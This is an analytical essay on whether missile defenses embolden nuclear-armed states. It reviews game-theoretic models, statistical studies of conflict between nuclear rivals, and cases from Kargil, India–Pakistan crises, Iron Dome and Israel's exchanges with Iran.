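When a territory is marginal, deterrence is difficult mainly because the defender may not think the territory is worth a war. A shield makes war less dangerous for the defender, so its promise to fight becomes more believable. When a territory is prized, both sides are willing to fight over it, so deterrence depends on making war damaging for the challenger. A shield that protects the challenger makes this harder.

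Suppose the defender can't raise its chance of winning above 0.7. With no shields, the challenger can take the marginal territory without a fight but leaves the prized one alone. With shields on both sides, the defender can protect the marginal territory but not the prized one, where it has to fight or give way. The shields therefore prevent a bloodless seizure of the marginal territory but create a risk of war over the prized one. Kashmir is probably more like the prized territory, since both governments value it highly.

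Without shields, both states would rather fight over the prized territory than give way if the defender's chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6. With shields on both sides, that range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8. This fits Schram's general finding that war becomes less likely as the nuclear danger grows, because shields reduce that danger.

Shields might also make wars longer by reducing the fear of nuclear accidents. In the model, evenly matched armies fight longest, and a long war leaves more time for an accident, so states that fear one try to finish quickly, sometimes by using a great deal of force. Schram applies this to the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest and defeated the revolution in about eight days. Khrushchev later told his son that events had moved so fast that the Americans possibly had no time to intervene. In 2019, India sent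 40,000 to 45,000 more soldiers and police to Kashmir when it ended the region's autonomy, and Pakistan had few ways to respond.

Neither case is strong evidence that nuclear danger was the reason, because governments have many reasons to end a revolt or a protest quickly. But if the reasoning is right, a state with a good shield would be under less pressure to hurry, and a border war could last longer.

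In the model, only the defender can build up its forces, and some results weaken if the challenger can too. The model doesn't cover disputes in which a state's survival is at stake. It also assumes that danger grows with the length of a war, but a heavy opening blow might itself set off escalation.

### When both sides have shields

Powell considered a defense on only one side, but his equations extend to two. If the states again look equally resolute, a crisis has a 4.2 percent chance of ending in a nuclear attack when neither has a shield. The chance rises to 6.9 percent if each side has a half-effective shield, and to about 18 percent if the shields are 90 percent effective. Neither side gains an advantage that would make the other give way sooner, and both hold out longer because disaster would harm them less. But the chance that a weapon strikes a given side falls from 4.2 percent to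 3.5 percent with half-effective shields and 1.8 percent with 90 percent effective ones. On these assumptions, mutual protection leads states to take much more risk in a crisis, but fewer people die on average.

Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, reach a different result for deliberate attacks. In their model, two states can attack each other repeatedly, and each refrains only if it cares enough about future punishment. Equal shields reduce the gain from a surprise attack and the harm from punishment in the same proportion, so peace is as easy to keep as before. Unequal shields make peace harder to keep. When the parameter for the benefit of attacking is 1, a state without a shield keeps the peace if it values the next period at least 25 percent as much as the present one. If it acquires a half-effective shield and its rival has none, it has to value the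 next period as much as the present one.

The two results are compatible. Equal shields may not make states more tempted to launch a deliberate strategic attack, but may still make them more willing to let a crisis continue. The second effect matters more for low-level conflict, since the states in Giacomello and Lambertini's model have no option between peace and a major attack.

A one-sided shield can also make its owner less likely to attack. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) models a state that may attack out of greed or out of fear that the other side is about to attack. A shield reduces the fear, because a surprise attack would do less harm, but it also reduces the punishment for attacking out of greed. In the model, the second effect is usually larger if governments care about the long run, because the fear of a surprise attack matters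 only in the first round of fighting, while protection from retaliation lasts for the rest of the war.

Evidence that mutual defense reduces hostility is thin. In *Nuclear Games*, Spring describes a Heritage Foundation exercise in which seven players acted as states in a world with many nuclear powers. Players threatened one another less often when defenses were more widespread. The players weren't risking real cities, so the exercise is weak evidence of how governments would weigh the risks.

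### What allies gain and what they fear

For a powerful state, an ally's border dispute is often closer to the marginal case than to the prized one. Schram's model therefore supports the common argument that missile defense makes a protector's promise to defend its allies more believable. NIPP (2022), a publication of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Russia and China aim missiles at the United States partly to limit what American leaders will do for allies.

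The Cold War argument for damage limitation also appears in the debate over China. Talmadge (2019) describes advocates who believe that the ability to limit damage could deter China even from conflicts well below the nuclear level. Green and Long (2017) consider it a vital contribution to American strategy and more feasible than its critics think. They were answering Glaser and Fetter, who argued that the United States couldn't keep nuclear superiority for long and would gain little from trying. NIPP (2025) summarizes the opposing worry, that an adversary afraid of a protected United States might strike first.

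Allies don't always feel safer when their partner is protected. In *A Double-Edged Sword*, Watts (2020) examines the record of American policy using two fears that allies have about each other: abandonment, in which the partner fails to help, and entrapment, in which the partner drags them into a war they don't want. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system to protect American territory from a small number of expected Chinese missiles. It generally helped relations with Japan, but many European allies feared abandonment because the system protected only the United States.

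Powell's model gives allies that host American bases a reason to fear being drawn into crises they would rather avoid, because a shield may make the United States intervene more often and press harder. An ally may also take more risks itself. It may take fewer if American interceptors also cover its cities, as some analysts believe Israel did in 1991.

A protector can limit the first danger by promising to help its ally only if someone else attacks first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that such a promise makes peace easier to keep, whereas a shield protects its owner no matter who started the war. But the promise works only if the protector can tell who started the fighting. India and Pakistan still disagree about who started their 2025 conflict, and a drone attack or cyberattack can be hard to trace.

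### When the rival can't tell how good the defense is

Powell assumes that both sides know how effective the defense is and are unsure only how much the other values what is in dispute. Uncertainty about the defense's quality raised the chance of war in the bargaining example. Added to Powell's model, it could cause crises that would not happen if both sides knew whether the defense was good or bad.

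Suppose the state from the first example faces an opponent with a resolve of 30 percent. If everyone knows the shield is 50 percent effective, the protected state's resolve is 18 percent and it gives way. If everyone knows the shield is 90 percent effective, the protected state's resolve is 53 percent and the opponent gives way. Neither case leads to a crisis. But if the opponent can't tell which shield it faces, either one can lead to a crisis. The opponent may resist, hoping the shield is the weaker one, and a state with the weaker shield may press on, hoping the opponent will believe it has the stronger one.

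In Powell's formula, an owner unsure of its shield responds to the average damage it expects, so a shield equally likely to stop 90 percent of the damage or none has the same effect as one that stops 45 percent. That gives a resolve of 17 percent. The rival may not use the average. A cautious rival will plan for the shield to work, especially when deciding how many missiles to build, while a reckless one may bet that the shield will fail.

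AI probably widens this gap in knowledge, because a software update could invisibly change how well a defense tracks targets, and even the owner may not know how well the update will work against a real attack.

A state can show its resolve more clearly with forces that its rival can see. In Schram's version with hidden resolve, a determined defender can deploy more troops than it needs, and a less determined one won't copy it because the troops are expensive whether or not war comes. In Powell's 2015 model, a state shows its resolve by raising the nuclear risk, which harms the state only if fighting breaks out, so the signal works only if the state sometimes fights.

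A rival can also test how good a defense is by sending some drones or missiles and counting how many get through. The defense would then have caused a low-level conflict even if neither government felt any safer. The test might not show the defense's full strength, since a defender that expects a larger attack later has a reason to keep its best software switched off.

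## Do nuclear-armed rivals fight more small conflicts?

India and Pakistan have clashed more often since both acquired nuclear weapons, but other nuclear rivals show no clear pattern. Researchers using different methods on much the same disputes have found either more small conflicts between nuclear rivals or no reliable difference.

All of this research depends on very few cases. Political scientists usually check whether a pair of states had a militarized interstate dispute in a given year, and call each such observation a pair-year. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) scores every pair-year from 1954 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 6 that combines hostility with battle deaths.

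| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| India–Pakistan | 1 | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States–China | 1 | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia | 1 | 57 | 1.00 |

Nuclear pairs look far more violent on average than the others, but 25 of the 44 had no conflict. I estimate from these averages that five pairs account for about 85 percent of the conflict between nuclear states: the three in the table, plus United States–Pakistan and China–Soviet Union. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter of it, though they make up only 2 percent of the pair-years. States that expect to fight have more reason to build nuclear weapons, so the averages can't show whether the weapons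 caused the fighting.

### Comparing all pairs of states

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) provides the best-known statistical support for the stability–instability paradox. It compares pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. When only one state had them, disputes and wars were both more likely. When both had them, war was much less likely, but the states took more risks in lesser disputes.

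Bailo and Goldsmith object to Rauchhaus's comparison group. He used every pair of states in the world, so most of the pairs without nuclear weapons would never fight anyway. They ask what effect anyone should expect nuclear weapons to have on relations between Botswana and Costa Rica. The sample also gives France and Britain, which are allies, the same weight as the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear-armed rivals will look unusually violent in such a sample even if their weapons make no difference.

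Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reexamined the question with methods they considered more appropriate, including a control for earlier conflict. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to have low-level conflicts. Previous work had implied that nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Only about a thousand nuclear pair-years exist, too few to observe a difference that large, and estimates of that size usually appear when one group has had almost no wars. The small sample also limits Bell and Miller's result, because a sizeable effect in either direction could fail to reach statistical significance.

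Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict between states when only one had nuclear weapons. They attribute it to new interests that a state takes on after it acquires the weapons, and they doubt that states use the weapons as cover for attacking stronger opponents. This matters for missile defense because the emboldenment argument assumes that states use their protection as cover for aggression. But *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, a 2023 reanalysis of their data, shows that the finding of extra aggression depends heavily on including all pairs of states and pooling them in one regression. With other ways of handling the differences between pairs, the more robust finding is that nuclear states are less likely to become targets.

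Another way to deal with the comparison problem is to predict which states will build nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Jo did this in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (2009) with an instrument, a variable that should affect a state's disputes only through its decision to build the weapons. They found that nuclear weapons raise a state's diplomatic status without much affecting whether it fights. This result depends on the instrument meeting that condition, and it's hard to think of anything that makes a government want nuclear weapons but has no other connection to its disputes. A 2020 reproduction with Gartzke and Jo's data and code matched their result on diplomatic recognition, but its published record doesn't cover the result on fighting.

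*Nuclear Weapons and Low-Level Military Conflict* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) may have the cleanest design. It covers only states that eventually acquired nuclear weapons, compares each one before and after it acquired them, and controls for events that affected every state in a given year. An arsenal made its owner less likely to be the target of disputes started by non-nuclear states, but it didn't seem to deter other nuclear states from starting them.

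So nuclear weapons may do little to prevent small conflicts between nuclear rivals. The paradox makes the stronger claim that nuclear weapons make these conflicts more likely. This is hard to test because only about ten states have ever built a nuclear arsenal, and each chose when to do it, often because it felt threatened. Any increase in small conflicts may therefore partly reflect the existing threat rather than the weapons.

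These studies may also understate conflict between nuclear-armed rivals because they count militarized interstate disputes, which involve a government's own forces. Rivals who switched from border clashes to arming each other's rebels would look more peaceful. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent* lists proxy warfare, military assistance, covert action and cyber operations as forms of indirect conflict.

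Atwell and Logan think the omission explains why earlier results were mixed. They may be right, and proxy attacks and cyber intrusions are the easiest low-level conflicts to start. But the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for influence on several continents, and they would probably have armed each other's enemies even without nuclear weapons.

### Pairs that could and couldn't strike back

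The paradox is about how secure each side's arsenal is, so comparing nuclear states with non-nuclear ones tests it only indirectly. Matthew Kroenig and Trager compared nuclear pairs with each other in a draft dated October 2015. They also modeled why arsenal security should matter.

In the model, two states divide something worth 1, and either can start a conventional war over it. If one does, both then decide at the same moment whether to launch nuclear weapons. A state with a chance *p* of winning the conventional war, at a cost *c*, compares

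value of conventional war = *p* − *c*

value of launching first = *b* − *c*_N(1 − *b*)

where *b* is its chance of winning a nuclear war by launching first, and *c*_N is what a nuclear war would cost it if the launch failed completely. Conventional war breaks out when one state prefers it to the status quo and neither state prefers launching first.

Suppose a state holds 20 percent of a disputed territory and has an even chance of winning the rest in a conventional war that would cost it 0.2. The war is worth 0.3 to the state, more than the 0.2 it already has, so it is tempted to fight. Let *c*_N be 5. If *b* is 80 percent, launching first is worth −0.2, so the war stays conventional. If *b* is 95 percent, launching first is worth 0.7. The other side can see this and would launch too, which would be worse for both than the status quo, so the dissatisfied state accepts its 20 percent. In this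 example, the state is no longer willing to start the war once *b* passes about 88 percent. An insecure arsenal on either side is enough to prevent the conventional war.

The model has no surprise attacks, because a state can launch only after a conventional war has started. It also allows an outcome where every state expects any challenge to lead to nuclear war, so none ever makes one. Kroenig and Trager set this outcome aside because nuclear states do have small conflicts. They acknowledge that other models have the opposite result, including Powell's, in which a nuclear advantage makes the state that has it more aggressive.

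The test covered all pairs of nuclear states from 1950 to 1992, which had 46 disputes over 624 pair-years. A pair counted as stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, and as unstable if at least one couldn't.

| | Pair-years with a dispute | Regression estimate for an average pair | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable pairs | 14 of 318 (4%) | 0.05% a year | almost 0 to 0.4% |
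| Stable pairs | 32 of 306 (10%) | 0.5% a year | almost 0 to 3.4% |

In the raw counts, stable pairs had disputes a little more than twice as often as unstable pairs. Kroenig and Trager's headline figure, a 952 percent increase, comes from their regression, which estimates the chance of a dispute for a hypothetical pair that is average in distance, military strength, trade and other respects. If that pair is unstable, its chance of a dispute in a given year is 0.0005, or one dispute in 2,000 years. Stability raises the chance to about 0.005, or one in 200 years, an increase of less than half a percentage point.

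The starting point, one dispute every 2,000 years, is probably so low because trade reduces conflict very strongly in the regression. A few pairs that trade heavily would pull up the average level of trade, so the imaginary pair probably resembles two trading partners more than the rivals people worry about.

The confidence intervals are also extremely wide. The estimate ranges from less than one in a billion to 0.4 percent for unstable pairs, and from about one in a million to 3.4 percent for stable pairs. Although the intervals overlap almost entirely, the coefficient for stability is more than three times its standard error. The evidence that stable pairs had more disputes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many more they had.

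Kroenig and Trager checked whether conflict-prone pairs had simply invested more in secure arsenals. They found no good instrument, so they predicted stability from each state's overall capabilities and added that prediction to the regression. The increase fell to roughly 400 percent. They also dropped the United States–Soviet Union and India–Pakistan pairs, and the coefficient fell from 1.05 to 0.32 but stayed significant. But the draft's table lists the same 624 pair-years for this check as for the full sample, which can't be right if two pairs were removed.

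I worry more about which pairs count as unstable. According to the draft's appendix, Israel and South Africa couldn't reach any other nuclear state, so every pair that includes either of them is unstable by definition. Bailo and Goldsmith list Britain and Israel among the pairs with no conflict in 44 years, but Israel's inability to strike Britain is unlikely to be the reason. Some stable pairs are just as friendly (Britain and the United States count as stable from 1955), so some of the bias runs the other way. Still, the difference between stable and unstable pairs may partly reflect whether the states had anything to fight about.

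### Three rivalries compared with artificial twins

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to solve this problem with a method called synthetic control, which builds a comparison for each rivalry. A program picks a weighted mix of other pairs of countries whose conflicts followed a similar course before the rivals both had nuclear weapons. They use this mix to estimate how the rivals would have behaved without nuclear weapons. The comparison for India–Pakistan is 57 percent Egypt–Israel, 32 percent Greece–Turkey and 11 percent Nicaragua–Costa Rica, plus a trace of Chile–Argentina.

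The study had enough earlier data for three rivalries, and only India and Pakistan fit the paradox. Conflict between them jumped after 1990, the year the study treats Pakistan as having become a nuclear state, while conflict in their twin barely changed. After India acquired nuclear weapons in 1988, conflict between China and India fell to nearly zero, but so did conflict in their twin. After 2006, conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than in their twin.

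Following Powell, Bailo and Goldsmith also asked whether the paradox applies only under certain conditions. A state that is weaker but cares more about the dispute should gain the most from nuclear weapons, because they turn a contest of strength into a contest of resolve. Pakistan fits this description, with less than 20 percent of India's capabilities and more at stake in Kashmir. Neither China nor India does in their dispute, because their border mattered little to either after the 1960s. North Korea fits even better than Pakistan, with less than 5 percent of American capabilities and its regime's survival at stake. This narrower version of the paradox therefore predicts an increase in conflict in two cases, and conflict rose between India and Pakistan but not between North Korea and the United States.

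Only four years of data were available for North Korea after 2006. In 2010, one of those years, a North Korean submarine almost certainly sank the South Korean warship Cheonan, killing 46 sailors. Their deaths don't raise the score for North Korea and the United States because none of them were American. But North Korea was hardly less aggressive decades before it had a bomb. It seized an American intelligence ship in 1968, shot down an American plane in 1969, killing 31, and killed two American soldiers in 1976.

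The India–Pakistan result also has problems. The pair of countries weighted most heavily in the synthetic twin signed a peace treaty in 1979, which may explain the twin's low level of conflict in the 1990s better than the absence of a second nuclear arsenal does. An insurgency also broke out in Indian-administered Kashmir at the end of the 1980s, just before the comparison's cutoff date, and synthetic control can't separate its effects from those of the weapons.

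Any war with at least a thousand deaths gets the same fatality score, and Bailo and Goldsmith average scores over five years. So the years around the Kargil War of 1999 score higher than those around the wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed more people. The increase after 1990 was mostly in persistent, smaller-scale violence, as the paradox predicts.

### The Ussuri River, 1969

In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the two armies fought there again later that month. Soviet officials hinted at strikes on China's nuclear sites, and negotiations began in the autumn. Writers often present the clashes as an early example of the stability-instability paradox, because both states had nuclear weapons and the fighting stayed limited.

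The 1969 Sino-Soviet border clashes are a poor example of stability, however. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, but by Kroenig and Trager's count it couldn't reliably deliver one to the Soviet Union until 1975. In their model, neither side should have started a border war in 1969, because the Soviet Union could have been tempted to disarm China, but China started one anyway. One of the gravest clashes between nuclear states therefore counts as a dispute between an unstable pair.

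Bailo and Goldsmith find that conflict between the two countries rose substantially after China's first test. After two decades it subsided to a level not markedly different from that before 1949, when neither had nuclear weapons. Data from the 1960s alone would therefore seem to support the paradox, even though the increase didn't last.

### Kargil, 1999

According to the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, India and Pakistan had fought three wars, in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, without settling the Kashmir dispute when both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A year later, Pakistan secretly moved a sizable force into remote mountain outposts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control. India took weeks to drive the force out, using air strikes and soldiers who scaled cliffs and fought hand to hand. More than a thousand people died. India never sent its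 army across the line, even though that would have made the fighting easier.

S. Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly disagree about the role of nuclear weapons. Kapur argues that they emboldened Pakistan to launch the operation. He cites a remark by Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, that Pakistan saw its nuclear capability as a deterrent to war with India. Bailo and Goldsmith reply that believing in a deterrent isn't the same as feeling emboldened, and that Bhutto wasn't in power when Pakistan planned the operation.

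To explain India's restraint, Kapur relies on V. P. Malik, the army chief at the time, who said that political leaders held back to win international support. Ganguly finds this implausible. The Indian public was angry, an election was coming, and the government had few qualms about using force, so he infers that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal held India back. He concedes that he has no incontrovertible public statement to prove it.

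Others disagree about the role of nuclear deterrence in Kargil. In CISAC's *Conditional restraint*, Kargil is not a case of nuclear deterrence, while Gerchicoff considers deterrence the most compelling explanation for why there was no full-scale war. The political scientist Russell Leng, quoted by Bailo and Goldsmith, saw "no solid evidence" for particular claims about why India held back.

If Ganguly is right that fear of nuclear war kept the Indian army on its own side of the line, a missile defense that Indian leaders trusted might have let it cross. If Malik's account is right, missile defense would have changed little, because India would still have wanted the support of other governments.

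### From Kargil to May 2025

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts six India–Pakistan crises with a nuclear dimension, beginning with Kargil. India's military response has changed greatly across these crises.

| Crisis | What set it off | What India did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops near Kargil | Retook the heights without crossing the Line of Control |
| 2001–02 | Attack on the Indian parliament | Mobilized its army for months but didn't attack |
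| 2008 | Attacks in Mumbai | No military strike |
| 2016 | Attack on an army base at Uri | Ground raids just across the line |
| 2019 | Bombing of a police convoy at Pulwama | Air strike near Balakot, beyond Kashmir |
| 2025 | Killing of 26 people at Pahalgam | Strikes on nine sites, then four days of fighting |

The Balakot raid was a larger escalation than its size suggests, because Indian aircraft hadn't bombed undisputed Pakistani territory since the 1971 war. Pakistan responded with an air raid the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. It returned him within days, and both governments claimed victory. The crisis could easily have escalated further if the pilot had died or if Pakistani bombs had killed Indian soldiers.

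After 2019, Indian leaders could reasonably have concluded that Pakistan would answer a limited air strike with one of its own. That would help explain why they felt able to hit nine sites in 2025, some of them deep in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. This is the red-line explanation of the paradox, with the addition that each side learns by trial where the line is. Park's paper on "nuclear opportunism," from Marine Corps University, similarly argues that stability at the nuclear level encouraged states to fight limited but high-stakes conventional wars in 2025.

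The brinkmanship explanation also has some support. India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days in 2025, amid phone calls from American officials, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, leaders have been acutely aware of nuclear risk in every crisis between nuclear adversaries. The two explanations may describe different stages of the same crisis, since a government can be confident when it orders the first strike and frightened a few days later.

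A yearly count of disputes would miss most of the change in how heavily India and Pakistan fight. The two countries have some kind of dispute in most years, so 2016, 2019 and 2025 would each add one to the count, although the fighting in 2025 was far heavier than in 2016. Schram's model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* implies that the nuclear era should have fewer conflicts but more aggressive ones, and a measure of only whether a dispute occurred can test just the first prediction.

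India also became more willing to strike Pakistan even though it had no shield against Pakistan's nuclear missiles. Pakistan's arsenal grew over these years, so India was, if anything, becoming more vulnerable. Better precision weapons, voters who rewarded retaliation, and experience from earlier crises are all more plausible reasons than a feeling of safety from nuclear attack.

### Why East Asia may differ from Cold War Europe

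Hiim and Tunsjø think a limited war in the seas off East Asia is more likely than a Soviet–American land war in Europe was before 1989. That is a low bar, because the superpowers never fought such a war, but the comparison helps show what makes a limited war look containable.

Geography is probably the most important difference. In Cold War Europe, a Soviet offensive would have overrun West German towns within days, in a country full of American soldiers and tactical nuclear weapons. Everyone knew that such a war would be very difficult to limit. China and the United States, by contrast, could fight over a reef or a blockade of Taiwan with ships and aircraft, without either losing any of its own territory. There are few civilians at sea, and it is easier to stop a naval battle than to persuade an army to give back a province. Leaders who believe a war at sea would be easier to limit may be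 more willing to start one, even though it could still turn nuclear.

The statistical record for the United States and China offers little support for the paradox so far. Conflict between them rose soon after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith see no clear further jump once China had them too, and conflict later declined substantially. But China couldn't reach the United States with nuclear weapons until 1981, according to Kroenig and Trager, and for most of the time since then its navy was too weak to contest the western Pacific. The conditions that Hiim and Tunsjø describe are recent, and the data end in 2010.

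### No pair in the record had a shield

None of these states had an effective defense against the other's strategic forces. The studies compare pairs with different degrees of vulnerability, from those in which both states could destroy each other to those in which one couldn't strike at all. Their findings apply to AI defenses only if those defenses would leave rivals in a position like that of one of these pairs.

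A nearly perfect shield on one side would leave the rival with weapons it couldn't deliver, like the weaker state in one of Kroenig and Trager's unstable pairs. Those pairs had disputes in 4 percent of years instead of 10, which suggests that the shield would reduce low-level conflict. The same happens in their model. In the example with a *b* of 80 percent, a shield that cut the damage from a nuclear war from 5 to 2 would raise the value of launching first from −0.2 to 0.4, above the 0.3 that a conventional war is worth, so neither side would dare to start a border war.

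But a rival that can't deliver its weapons is in much the same position as a state that has none. Rauchhaus found more disputes and more wars in pairs with only one nuclear state, and Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in them. These results don't contradict Kroenig and Trager's draft, because they come from comparisons with non-nuclear pairs, while the draft makes comparisons with stable nuclear pairs. With a perfect shield, India might have fewer clashes with Pakistan than it does today but still more than if neither country had ever built a bomb.

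A state that never had a usable arsenal may also behave quite differently from one whose arsenal is losing its value. Britain and Israel had no quarrel, whereas Pakistan would be losing its main protection against a stronger neighbor during an ongoing dispute. The data also include nothing comparable to the partial shields that governments can actually build.

Waiting for more data won't help much. If shields raised the share of years with a dispute from 10 to 15 percent, researchers would need about 680 pair-years with shields and 680 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. They would need even more in practice, because disputes cluster within the same few pairs. All the nuclear pairs in the world produced only 1,115 pair-years between 1954 and 2010.

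## Have missile defenses and drones led to more fighting?

Israel has fought repeatedly behind working missile defenses since 2011, so its record is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether such defenses embolden the countries that have them. When rockets and missiles killed few people in Israel, its leaders sometimes escalated less than they otherwise might have. But the same protection also made it less risky for them to attack Iran. Drones, which reduce an attacker's own losses, also seem to limit escalation in some cases and make attacks easier to risk in others.

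All of these wars were fought with conventional weapons. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but none of its opponents has any. The wars can therefore show whether leaders fight more readily when ordinary missiles do less damage, but not how leaders would behave if they were protected from strategic attack.

A defense could affect the decision to start a conflict differently from the decision to escalate one, so the table lists what triggered each round of fighting separately from how far Israel escalated it.

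| Round | What set it off | What the defenses stopped | How far Israel went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008–09 | Rocket fire after a truce lapsed | Nothing, because Israel had no rocket defense yet | Air strikes, then a ground invasion |
| Gaza, 2012 | Rocket fire, then Israel's killing of Hamas's military chief | About 420 rockets | Eight days of air strikes |
| Gaza, 2014 | Murder of three Israeli teenagers, Israeli raids, rocket fire | About 735 rockets | Air strikes, then a ground invasion |
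| Gaza, 2021 | Clashes in Jerusalem, then Hamas rockets | About 90% of rockets heading for built-up areas | Eleven days of air strikes |
| Iran, April 2024 | Israel's killing of Iranian generals in Damascus | 99% of about 320 missiles and drones | One small strike |
| Iran, October 2024 | Israel's killing of Hamas and Hezbollah leaders | Most of about 180 ballistic missiles | Three waves of strikes on 20 sites |
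| Iran, June 2025 | Israeli attack on nuclear and missile sites | 86% of ballistic missiles | Twelve days of air strikes |
| Iran, 2026 | American and Israeli attack | Almost 90% of ballistic missiles fired at Israel | Forty days of air strikes before a ceasefire |

### Gaza: fewer invasions or longer wars?

Iron Dome, which Israel first used in combat in April 2011, shoots down short-range rockets. Its radar tracks each rocket, its software predicts where the rocket will land, and the crew fires only at rockets heading for built-up areas.

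According to The Strategy Bridge, a military affairs journal, Israeli planners wanted a defense of this kind because rockets could reach Israeli towns, ceasefires kept breaking down, and the only military response available was escalation. Israel bombarded southern Lebanon in 1996, and in 2006 it followed an air offensive there with a ground invasion. It invaded Gaza in January 2009, after armed groups there had fired more than 2,000 rockets in a year.

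Israel's 2012 conflict with armed groups in Gaza supports the view that missile defense can encourage restraint. The groups fired about 1,500 rockets in eight days, and Israel called up tens of thousands of reservists but accepted a ceasefire without sending them into Gaza. Mandel (2026) argues in *No, the Iron Dome Doesn't Make Israel More Aggressive* that interceptions allowed time for the ceasefire talks. Even Bermant, who thinks missile defense now encourages war, agrees that Iron Dome removed the need for a ground offensive that year.

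Israel invaded Gaza in 2014 only after Hamas fighters had crossed into Israel through a tunnel. Mandel infers that Hamas turned to tunnels and raids from the sea because rockets alone could no longer provoke a ground war. Hamas may have had other reasons to dig tunnels, but in the later wars Israel's opponents again shifted toward attacks that interceptors can't stop.

The journalist Nathan Thrall takes the opposite view. Mandel quotes him as writing that Iron Dome "lowers the perceived cost to Israel of escalating or extending or initiating attacks." The 2014 war gives this some support. It lasted seven weeks and killed about 2,200 Palestinians, while the 2008–09 war lasted three weeks and killed about 1,400. People in Tel Aviv could live through weeks of rocket fire with few casualties, so the public put less pressure on the government to end the war quickly. Iron Dome made a long air campaign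 easier for Israel to sustain, but it did much less to reduce the risks of an invasion because it didn't protect soldiers inside Gaza, 67 of whom died.

Mandel says the effect of Iron Dome isn't open to legitimate debate, but Israel's invasions prove little about it. Israel invaded in two of the three big rocket campaigns before Iron Dome (1996, 2006 and 2008–09). It invaded in one of the three Gaza rounds afterward, and it sent troops into Lebanon in October 2024 after a year of fire from Hezbollah, which makes two invasions in four later campaigns. If the four invasions had been spread at random among the seven campaigns, at least two would have fallen in the first three about 63 percent of the time.

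Casualty data give firmer support to one part of the restraint argument, that Iron Dome gave a government that wanted only to protect its towns from rockets less reason to invade. Ground assaults on Gaza's rockets were expensive and prevented few casualties, while interception became increasingly cost-effective. The same data suggest that more rockets hit populated areas in 2012 than the official figures show, so the true interception rate may have been well below the reported one. If so, Israel's restraint that year rested partly on its leaders and public believing the system worked better than it did.

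Rocket fire can also change how people vote. *Terrorism and Voting* (Getmansky and Zeitzoff, 2014) compared Israeli towns inside and outside the range of Gaza's rockets before Iron Dome was deployed. Right-wing parties won 2 to 6 percentage points more of the vote in towns within range. A defense that makes rockets less frightening might therefore reduce support for hawkish governments. But residents behind Iron Dome still hear sirens and run for shelter, so the effect could easily be small.

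### When the other side fires more

Iron Dome may have increased low-level conflict by emboldening Israel's enemies rather than Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome's success may inadvertently weaken Israeli deterrence* reports that two defense experts, Jacob Nagel and Jonathan Schanzer, think high interception rates make Israeli leaders complacent and tempt their enemies to strike harder. Israel tolerates more rocket fire before launching a decisive operation, and its enemies learn that they can fire more without provoking one. In one week, they fired about 400 rockets, and the Israeli response was by then familiar.

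This would be a real increase in small attacks, but the unprotected side would start them. It is close to what the red-line reading of the stability–instability paradox predicts, since both sides know roughly how much violence the other will tolerate.

This kind of restraint can also do harm later. On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people. Mandel sets that attack aside because it was not about rockets. But if Iron Dome helped Israeli governments live with a well-armed Hamas for a decade, it contributed to the conditions for the attack. Nobody can say how much, because Israeli leaders had other reasons to leave Hamas in place, including avoiding the burden of governing Gaza themselves.

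*The Last Missile War?*, an article from the Israeli military, was more hopeful. It argued that as defenses improved, Israel, Hamas and Hezbollah would all expect to gain less from an all-out missile war, which could encourage restraint and even prevent such wars. Hezbollah and Israel have since fought two, one from 2023 to 2024 and another that began in March 2026.

Foreign opinion also restrains protected states. In *The Almost Impenetrable Dome*, Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, writes that during the 2021 fighting foreign leaders and journalists asked why Israel had to devastate Gaza when Iron Dome protected Israelis so well. A CNN interviewer asked him why Israel didn't give the system to Gaza. A state finds it harder to justify killing many people when few of its own have died. The legal scholars Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) argue, partly from data on Iron Dome,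 that the laws of war should encourage states to use missile defenses. If courts or allies held protected states to stricter limits on force than unprotected ones, some governments might see a reason not to buy defenses.

### Iran's two barrages in 2024

In April 2024, Iran attacked Israel directly from its own territory for the first time, after an Israeli air strike killed senior Iranian generals in Damascus. American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped Israel stop nearly everything Iran fired, and the attack killed nobody. President Biden reportedly told Prime Minister Netanyahu to "take the win." *How Iran's Attack Could Change Israel's Strategy* (2024) argued that effective defenses give leaders more time to decide and might remove the need to retaliate. Five days after the attack, Israel limited its response to a strike on an air defense site near Isfahan.

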